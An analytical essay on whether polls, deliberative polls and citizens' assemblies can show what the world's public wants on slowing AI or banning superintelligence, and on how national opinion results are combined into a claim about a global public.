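In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted that many individuals know little about politics and give unstable answers, but defended polls as a measure of what the public as a whole wants. If people's errors are random, mistaken yes and no answers roughly cancel out, and a large sample reveals the public's underlying preferences. Page and Shapiro examined more than 1,000 questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly. Opinion did not change significantly on more than half of them, and when it did change, it usually responded sensibly to events.

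Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether governments should slow AI. Of these, 300 have thought about it, and 180 of them (60%) say yes. The other 700 have no opinion and guess, so about 350 say yes. The pollster finds that about 530 people, or 53%, want AI slowed.

The guesses leave the right side ahead, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but they cut its lead from 20 points to six. In a sample of 1,000, a result of 53% is within the margin of error of a tie. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question therefore pull the result toward 50%, which can hide a real majority.

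Now suppose that the 700 lean slightly toward no, perhaps because the only AI they know is a chatbot that helps their children with homework. If 40% of them say yes, the total is 460 out of 1,000 (180 + 280), and the pollster reports a majority against slowing AI. Whenever fewer than 320 of the 700, or about 46%, say yes, the poll result contradicts the majority view among people who have thought about it. A larger sample would not help, because the new respondents would lean the same way.

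There are good reasons to expect such a lean in opinions about AI. People in the same country see much of the same news, and many have watched the same films about murderous robots. People who know little about AI may assume it is good if their government promotes it as a path to wealth. Page and Shapiro themselves accepted that misleading information could push the whole public in one direction. Measured differences between countries are especially likely to be distorted, since the lean could be toward fear in one country and hope in another.

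The political scientist Scott Althaus tried to measure the effect of ignorance on poll results in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). American election surveys included short quizzes on politics, so he could compare well-informed and badly informed people of the same age, sex, income, education and so on. He then estimated how each respondent would have answered with a top score on the quiz. For example, if 50% of well-informed retired women in the South supported a policy and 30% of badly informed ones did, he would raise his estimate for the second group to 50%. He added up these estimates to simulate the opinions of an informed public.

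On average, simulated opinion differed from actual opinion by about seven percentage points, and the leading answer changed on a substantial minority of questions. Errors had therefore not fully canceled out. Althaus also found that badly informed people said "don't know" more often, so the results overrepresented the opinions of better-informed people.

A seven-point shift would be enough to turn the 51% that Politico and Public First found for slowing AI into a clear majority or a clear minority. The same shift would still leave a large majority for the independent safety standards that Quinnipiac found 86% of Americans want.

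Althaus's method assumes that if people who know little learned more, they would think like similar people who already know more. But people who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways that a survey doesn't record. Gallup's data on AI have the same problem. Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that frequent users of AI tend to trust it more and worry less, but Gallup doesn't know whether using AI reassures people or reassured people use AI. If the second explanation is right, teaching a worried person to use a chatbot would do little to reassure them.

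Nobody knows what a fully informed person would think about superintelligence. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 experts and experienced forecasters, 11 worried about AI and 11 skeptical, debate the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the skeptics. If well-informed people disagree this much after two months of debate, a simulation can't identify one opinion that everyone would reach with more knowledge.

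### Informing people before asking them

Pollsters can also try to inform a small sample of the public directly, rather than simulate what an informed public would think. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to do this and held the first one in Britain in 1994. Researchers interview a random sample of people and invite them to a weekend of discussion, in person or by video. They send everyone a briefing that supporters and opponents of each proposal have checked. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original questions again in private, without having to reach an agreement.

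A control group answers the same questions twice but does not take part in the event, so researchers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of news that everyone saw.

Opinions can change a great deal when people learn more about an issue. In deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. An ordinary poll would have found only the initial narrow majority, which a small price rise might have eliminated.

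Meta has paid for several such events on its own products, which it calls Community Forums. A 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality had nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Meta held two more on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the 2023 forum, which included people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in all four countries said that AI had a positive effect. Majorities also accepted chatbots that behave like humans, and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

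The forums showed that ordinary people in very different countries can discuss AI online in an organized way. Their results are much less useful for deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, because Meta chose the subjects, which included how openly chatbots should deal with users and how long companies should keep data. Participants' acceptance of a chatbot that tells them it is a machine doesn't show whether they want a far more powerful one to exist.

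The content of a briefing also affects people's opinions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about such risks, without becoming less worried about problems like bias and misinformation. A forum that briefs people only on how chatbots should behave will therefore probably leave them less worried about losing control of AI than one that includes that danger. Critics and developers would both need to approve the briefing, but they disagree about how likely the danger is.

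### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, began its Global Dialogues in 2024. Every few months it asks roughly 1,000 people in some 70 countries what they hope for and fear from AI. Participants write some answers in their own words and then vote on what others have written. The project can then look for statements that people of different ages, religions and regions all accept. This format also partly addresses Pierre Bourdieu's complaint that pollsters impose their own questions, because participants can raise subjects the organizers hadn't thought of.

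Global Dialogues recruits participants mainly through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay, and uses quotas to make the group resemble the world in age, sex and region. But it can fill a quota for rural African women only with those who are online and know about paid research. Its questions are better than those of other online panels, but it has the same weaknesses they usually have.

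The project's sample is also too small to describe individual countries. A thousand people in 70 countries is about 14 per country, which would give a margin of error of ±26 points even if the project had selected them at random. Taking part doesn't teach people much about AI either, because they read one another's opinions rather than a balanced briefing. The project is probably most useful for finding ideas and worries that Pew and Gallup could then ask representative samples about.

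### A global citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly involves more deliberation than a poll. Its members, chosen by lot, study a subject for weeks or months and then write recommendations together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly to help slow the development of the most advanced AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

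The proposal starts from September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted a slower pace. Landemore and Tang argue that companies can't simply agree to this, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would gain from its own restraint. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and would leave only for fear that the others will.

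With some invented numbers, suppose a slowdown that both governments respect is worth 10 to each of them, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the rival will keep its word, slowing down is the better choice when:

10p > 4, so p > 40%

Neither government needs to be forced if each becomes confident enough that the other will comply. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories could verify what companies are doing, but the companies choose the evaluators and set the thresholds for danger, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. An assembly that neither the companies nor the governments control is supposed to be that witness.

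This solution works only if the game is a stag hunt. If a government values racing ahead while its rival waits at 12, it will race even if it is certain the rival will keep its word. Landemore and Tang reject that valuation because a disaster caused by racing would ruin the leading country too. Their argument will not persuade someone who considers disaster very unlikely, so it returns to the disagreement between the forecasters.

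An assembly also couldn't inspect data centers itself. Its members would have to rely on inspectors, and the Chinese and US governments would have to trust those inspectors first. The assembly could help by choosing the inspectors, questioning them in public and announcing when a company or government refused to answer. But if seats followed the adult population, about 19 of every 100 members would be Chinese, and the Chinese government could weaken the assembly by refusing to let them take part or speak freely.

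Landemore's earlier essay was about a different task, writing a global constitution for AI. It suggested starting with a much faster step, in which AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. Online discussions between people would follow, and then national assemblies and a final global one if time allowed. Landemore points out that Anthropic has already interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

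Such a consultation would reach only people who already use AI, who are more enthusiastic about it than people who don't. Landemore accepts that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That reply is reasonable for a text that people can amend, but it would be a weak defense of a decision to build superintelligence, which later generations might be unable to correct.

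The chatbots could also influence the answers. The essay cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Companies would in effect be using their own products to ask whether the public wants those products and to summarize the replies.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

A global citizens' assembly, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, has met before. Its organizers used a population database to pick 100 points on the map at random, with more densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Organizations near each point then approached several people in streets and homes. From the resulting pool of about 675, the organizers held a second lottery to select 100 members who, as a group, resembled the world's population in sex, age, education, region and concern about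 climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and received interpretation, payment, and help with computers and internet connections.

The group included people that online panels almost never reach, such as villagers who had never used a computer, which is strong evidence that organizers can recruit a global assembly on AI. But the selection was not fully random, because local organizations decided whom to approach. People who agree to spend 68 hours discussing climate change are also probably more patient and public-spirited than their neighbors.

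A group of 100 can also give the wrong answer by chance. If 55% of all adults would favor a proposal after deliberating, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 would lack a majority for it nearly one time in five. Organizers could reduce the risk by holding several assemblies at once and checking whether they agree.

The assembly was much less successful at influencing governments. It presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, before its own meetings had finished. No government had promised to adopt or even answer its recommendations, and Nicole Curato and colleagues, who evaluated the assembly, found that it had little direct effect on the negotiations. An assembly on AI with no agreed role would probably be ignored too, especially if it asked a powerful country to give up its lead in AI.

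### Whether deliberation gives authority

Deliberation removes some of the objections to polls, because participants know what the question means, hear the case against their own view and have time to change their minds. But like a poll, deliberation does not by itself authorize a decision, because the people who did not take part have not agreed to let the participants decide for them.

Supporters of deliberative polls often say that these polls show what the whole public would think if it had the chance to learn. Even if they do, they don't show what the public has actually accepted.

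The philosopher Cristina Lafont also argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that as members of a representative sample learn more about an issue, their opinions become less representative of the public's. Suppose 40% of the public supports a ban on superintelligence, but 70% of the sample supports it after a month of study. A government that follows the sample would be overruling the public that the sample was chosen to represent. Everyone else would have to defer to strangers without having heard the arguments that persuaded them.

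In 2004, a citizens' assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. The government had promised a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed, and required 60% support. In 2005 the proposal won 57.7% and failed. Public support was far below the assembly's near-unanimity, and the members' knowledge did not entitle them to ignore the result.

The match was closer in Ireland, where 64% of a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that abortion be allowed without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters agreed the following year to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly helped politicians see that change was possible, but they gained the power to make it only through the referendum.

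Landemore has increasingly had to address this question of power in her proposals. A version in Fortune (2023) gave the United Nations the authority to commission the process because it was the likeliest source of legitimacy in world politics. The August 2026 essay also asked governments and the UN for official standing, money and a commitment to act. The assembly proposed a month later would be independent of national governments, which should make it more credible, but nobody would have to obey it.

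Landemore hopes that a global constitution for AI could gain force gradually, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments that ignored the constitution would damage their reputations and perhaps lose access to chips and shared research. But the declaration began with a formal vote by governments in the UN General Assembly in 1948, with 48 in favor, none against and eight abstaining.

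*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also suggests a narrower job for an assembly, which could meet before an emergency and set limits on what officials may do. It could decide, for example, that a regulator may shut down a system that copies itself without permission, but may not read users' conversations. After the emergency, it could judge whether the regulator had kept to those limits. A parliament would still have to pass a law to make the limits binding, and that law would bind only companies within the state's jurisdiction. But assembly members who had spent weeks weighing shutdown powers against privacy would give the parliament better guidance than poll respondents who had thought about them for 20 seconds.

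## Whether national majorities add up to a global public

Anyone reporting what "the world" thinks about AI risk must first combine the national poll results. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different answers. Even if everyone accepted one figure, it would not settle whether the world's people form a global public, a single body that could hold a view or give authority.

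### Counting countries or counting people

In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that 19% of Indians, 50% of Americans and 47% of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI. According to UNICEF's population figures, India has about 1,034 million adults, the United States 274 million and Greece 8 million. The median of the three results is the Greek one, 47%. If each country counts in proportion to its adults, the result is much lower:

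(1,034 × 19% + 274 × 50% + 8 × 47%) ÷ 1,316 = 26%

| Method | Mainly concerned | Who counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 47% | Countries |
| Simple average | 39% | Countries |
| Weighted by adult population | 26% | Adults |
| Weighted by adult population, without people who gave no answer | 31% | Adults, with non-answerers assumed to think like their compatriots |

Using the median country's result gives each country equal weight, as in the United Nations General Assembly, while weighting by population gives each person equal weight, as in a world referendum. With population weighting, Indians make up 79% of the three-country total and largely decide the result.

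The median can change a lot when one small country replaces another. If South Korea, where 16% were mainly concerned, took Greece's place, the median would drop from 47% to 19%, while the weighted figure would barely move. The weighted figure instead depends heavily on India's survey, where an error of five points would shift it by about four. About 26% of Indians gave none of Pew's three answers, so leaving out such people raises the weighted figure to 31%.

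Across all 25 countries in Pew's survey, the choice between weighting by population and using country medians matters less, with concern leading excitement by roughly two to one either way. Weighting by adult population gives about 30% mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited, close to the medians of 34% and 16%.

Switzerland respects both kinds of equality by requiring a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to approve any change to its constitution. A claim about world opinion could face a similar double test. More people are mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited in 23 of the 25 countries surveyed and among their adults as a whole, so that claim would pass. The stronger claim that most people are mainly concerned would not, because the share did not exceed 50% in any country. Even a claim that passes applies only to the countries surveyed, and China was not one of them.

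### One public or many divided ones

Bautista and colleagues seem to offer better evidence for a single public. They surveyed data from about 42,000 adults in the International Social Survey Programme and found that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI.

To calculate this share, the researchers fitted a statistical model that took account only of the country each person lived in. The share is the variation between countries divided by the total variation, as *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* explains. With yes-or-no answers, such as worried or not worried, statisticians measure differences between countries in log-odds, the logarithm of the share saying yes divided by the share saying no. They set the variation among individuals at 3.29, a constant that comes from the model. *Effects of Housing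 Deprivation on Health*, a Spanish study that used the same kind of model, gives the formula:

Share between countries = V ÷ (V + 3.29)

V is the variance of the countries' log-odds. Suppose 60% of people are worried in one country and 40% in another. Their log-odds are about +0.405 and −0.405, so V is 0.405², or 0.164, and the share is:

0.164 ÷ (0.164 + 3.29) = 0.047, or about 5%

Two countries with opposite majorities can therefore produce a share as low as the one in the study. Even if 90% were worried in one country and 10% in the other, the share would be only about 59%.

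The share also doesn't measure how much people agree. It would be zero whether 95% of people in every country were worried or only half were. The percentages show that the countries are divided. On average, about 60% of people worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them. Worry about jobs ranged from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, so most people were worried in some countries but not in others.

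An older survey shows the same pattern. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyzed Pew interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Differences between the economies explained 5 to 7% of the variation in opinion, yet the share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% to 85% across them.

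Some of the variation within countries may also be noise from respondents who guess. Random guesses pull every country's result toward 50%, which makes countries look more alike than they would if everyone had a firm opinion.

The low share suggests that a world vote on AI would divide people within each country. A worried Finn would have many allies in the Philippines and many opponents in Finland. National elections work in a similar way, since most towns contain supporters of more than one party. If nearly everyone in each country thought alike, the vote would instead set nations against one another, and people in small countries might lose every time. Disagreement within countries is therefore no reason to deny that a global public could exist, though it doesn't create one.

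### Whether people agree on who should act

People who share a worry may disagree about who should act on it. Someone who tells a pollster that governments should agree on international safety rules might mainly support safety, government action or international rules. Researchers separate these preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random.

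*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers mixed these features at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to be international. If people chose safety proposals more often, the emphasis on safety must have been the reason.

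They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gaps in favor of governments over firms and international over national rules were only about three points each. These figures understate the preferences somewhat, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. If p is how often safety won when the purposes differed, then:

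0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%, so p is about 60%

The same calculation for international rules gives about 53%, a very narrow win.

People also chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time. Position on the screen mattered about as much as safety, and about four times as much as whether the rules were international. The order was random, so this did not bias the results, but it suggests that many people did not think hard about their choices. About four in ten failed a demanding test of whether they had read a question properly, and in India more than half did. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

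Countries differed most on the questions that matter for a mandate:

| Country | Purpose | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
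| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

Germany and the United Kingdom were the only countries where people clearly favored all three of safety, governments and international rules. China and the United States, whose cooperation a treaty on advanced AI would need most, were the only two where people had no preference for international rules.

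Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed about 2,000 people in each country, so each country counts about equally in their combined results. But China and India have about 78% of the adults in the seven countries, and their respondents had the weakest preference for safety. Weighting by population would shrink the 12-point gap. It might also remove the small lead for international rules, since Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

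A conjoint result also doesn't show what most people prefer, because those who care strongly about a feature have more influence on it. Suppose 40 of 100 people always choose the international proposal. The other 60 care more about safety and prefer national rules only when both proposals have the same purpose. If that happens in half of the pairs, these 60 will choose the international proposal a quarter of the time, because safety will lead them to it in half of the remaining pairs. Overall, it will win:

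0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 25% = 55%

The international proposal wins more often, although 60% of people prefer national rules.

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* (Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, 2024) tested more detailed proposals for international agreements with 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in how many countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who wrote the agreement, how strongly it was enforced and which problem it covered. People most strongly preferred broad participation. They also wanted some form of enforcement and, across the six countries, preferred the UN to lead. The effects were modest, as the charts of how often people chose proposals with each feature use a scale from about 40 to 55%.

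The preference for the UN fits the finding that the United States, China and the European Union each face distrust in many countries. It need not contradict the Chinese preference for national rules in the other experiment, because every proposal in Gallego and colleagues' experiment was international, so nobody could choose national regulation. A Chinese respondent might want the UN to lead any global agreement and still prefer not to have one.

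Americans agree more about whether someone should oversee advanced AI than about who should run it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for the research organization RAND. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

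Among those who chose an arrangement rather than "none of the above", more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues see this as openness to cooperation, but a partnership between the American government and American companies would involve no other country. They interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody with such systems, or that nobody should operate them.

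This was an ordinary survey question, so unlike a conjoint experiment, it can't separate the features people cared about. The researchers instead looked for links between answers and found that each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". This doesn't show that persuading people of the need for monitoring would make them more internationalist. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar gap between general support for international governance and low to middling trust in governments or companies to do it well.

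### Who should have a vote

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin asked how a democracy should decide who belongs to it. A democracy cannot settle this by a vote, because it would first need to know who may vote. Goodin argued that membership by country or nation is at best a rough substitute for including everyone whose interests a decision affects.

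Nobody can know who a decision will affect until it has been made. If Americans voted on whether to allow superintelligence, Kenyans might not be affected if the vote failed, but every Kenyan might die if it passed. If only those actually affected could vote, nobody could tell beforehand whether Kenyans should be included. Goodin therefore concluded that a democracy should include everyone who might be affected by any decision it could make. Taken seriously, this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

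Many people find that conclusion absurd. They might give a vote only to people whom a law binds, which would exclude Kenyans from an American decision about an American company. That rule seems reasonable for a law that taxes chatbots, but much less so for one that governs a technology that could kill people who never lived under American law.

Under Goodin's principle, weighting polls by population makes more sense than taking a median across countries, because the people affected are individuals, not states. Polls could also show that a national decision went against the wishes of most of the people it might affect. But Kenyans would be entitled to vote even if a poll had already found they agreed with Americans, just as a citizen doesn't lose the right to vote by living in a town where everyone supports the same party.

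### Whether the world could act as one people

Giving everyone a vote would achieve little if the votes could not produce a workable decision. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) addressed this problem in *Can there be a global demos?*, with issues such as climate change and infectious diseases in mind. A demos is a people capable of governing itself. They judge a population by whether it could be organized to make joint decisions democratically and act on them consistently. People can do this without a common language or culture, and a global people might be able to govern itself on some issues before others.

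Consistency is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the world's adults fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban on superintelligence | Mandatory safety tests | Current rules |
| B | Mandatory safety tests | Current rules | Ban on superintelligence |
| C | Current rules | Ban on superintelligence | Mandatory safety tests |

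A pollster who offered two options at a time could find that two-thirds of respondents preferred the ban to safety tests, two-thirds preferred safety tests to the current rules, and two-thirds preferred the current rules to the ban. A campaigner could cite any of these genuine majorities as the will of humanity, even though no policy would have majority support over both of the others.

Polls could show whether opinion on AI forms such a cycle if they asked people in many countries to rank the same policies. If most people saw the options as a scale from loose to strict and ranked each option by how close it was to the point they preferred, the cycle could not arise. Group C would then be unusual, because its members prefer both the loosest and strictest options to the one in between. Widespread agreement on the scale would be good evidence that a global public could decide consistently,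 even if people disagreed about which point on it was best.

That evidence would show that the world's people are able to act together, but they do not yet have an institution for doing so. Surveys suggest some willingness to create one. *Public international redistribution in high income countries (2025)* cites research by Ghassim and Pauli that found worldwide support for a democratic world government limited to global issues. But people may like the general idea much more than any actual text, as with the European constitution. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi has since examined whether a democratic world state would be feasible and desirable.

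### Authority through states

Many philosophers and most governments think that authority over AI has to come through states. The usual basis for this view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy*, is that a state earns the right to tax and use force by giving its citizens an equal say in its laws. David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that demanding forms of self-government depend on trust, some shared principles and a fairly stable membership. These are easier to find within a country than across the world.

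Opponents of global democracy often sum up their case as "no global demos, no global democracy". Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* examines four interpretations of this slogan and finds none convincing as a case against pursuing global democracy. One difficulty with Miller's argument is that trust can follow from shared institutions as well as precede them. Many countries contained people with different languages and loyalties when they first held elections.

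If authority comes through states, neither the median nor the weighted average has a special role. Suppose 70% of Indians and 40% of Greeks supported an AI treaty. The Indian result would give India's government a reason to sign, but it would not oblige Greece to join, even though a large majority of the two countries' combined adults would support the treaty. Agreement in many countries would matter because more governments might then consent, and each would bring its own authority to the treaty.

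Polls would be especially useful where a government's consent might not reflect its people's wishes. If a dictator signed a treaty that most citizens opposed, a reliable poll would weaken the claim that the country had agreed in more than a legal sense.

The hardest case for this view is a state that refuses to sign an agreement not to build superintelligence. It could build superintelligence with the full approval of its own citizens and endanger everyone in the countries that had signed. Supporters of state authority could appeal to other countries' right to defend themselves, which does not depend on a world majority. They would still have to explain how great and how certain the danger must be before that right allows force.
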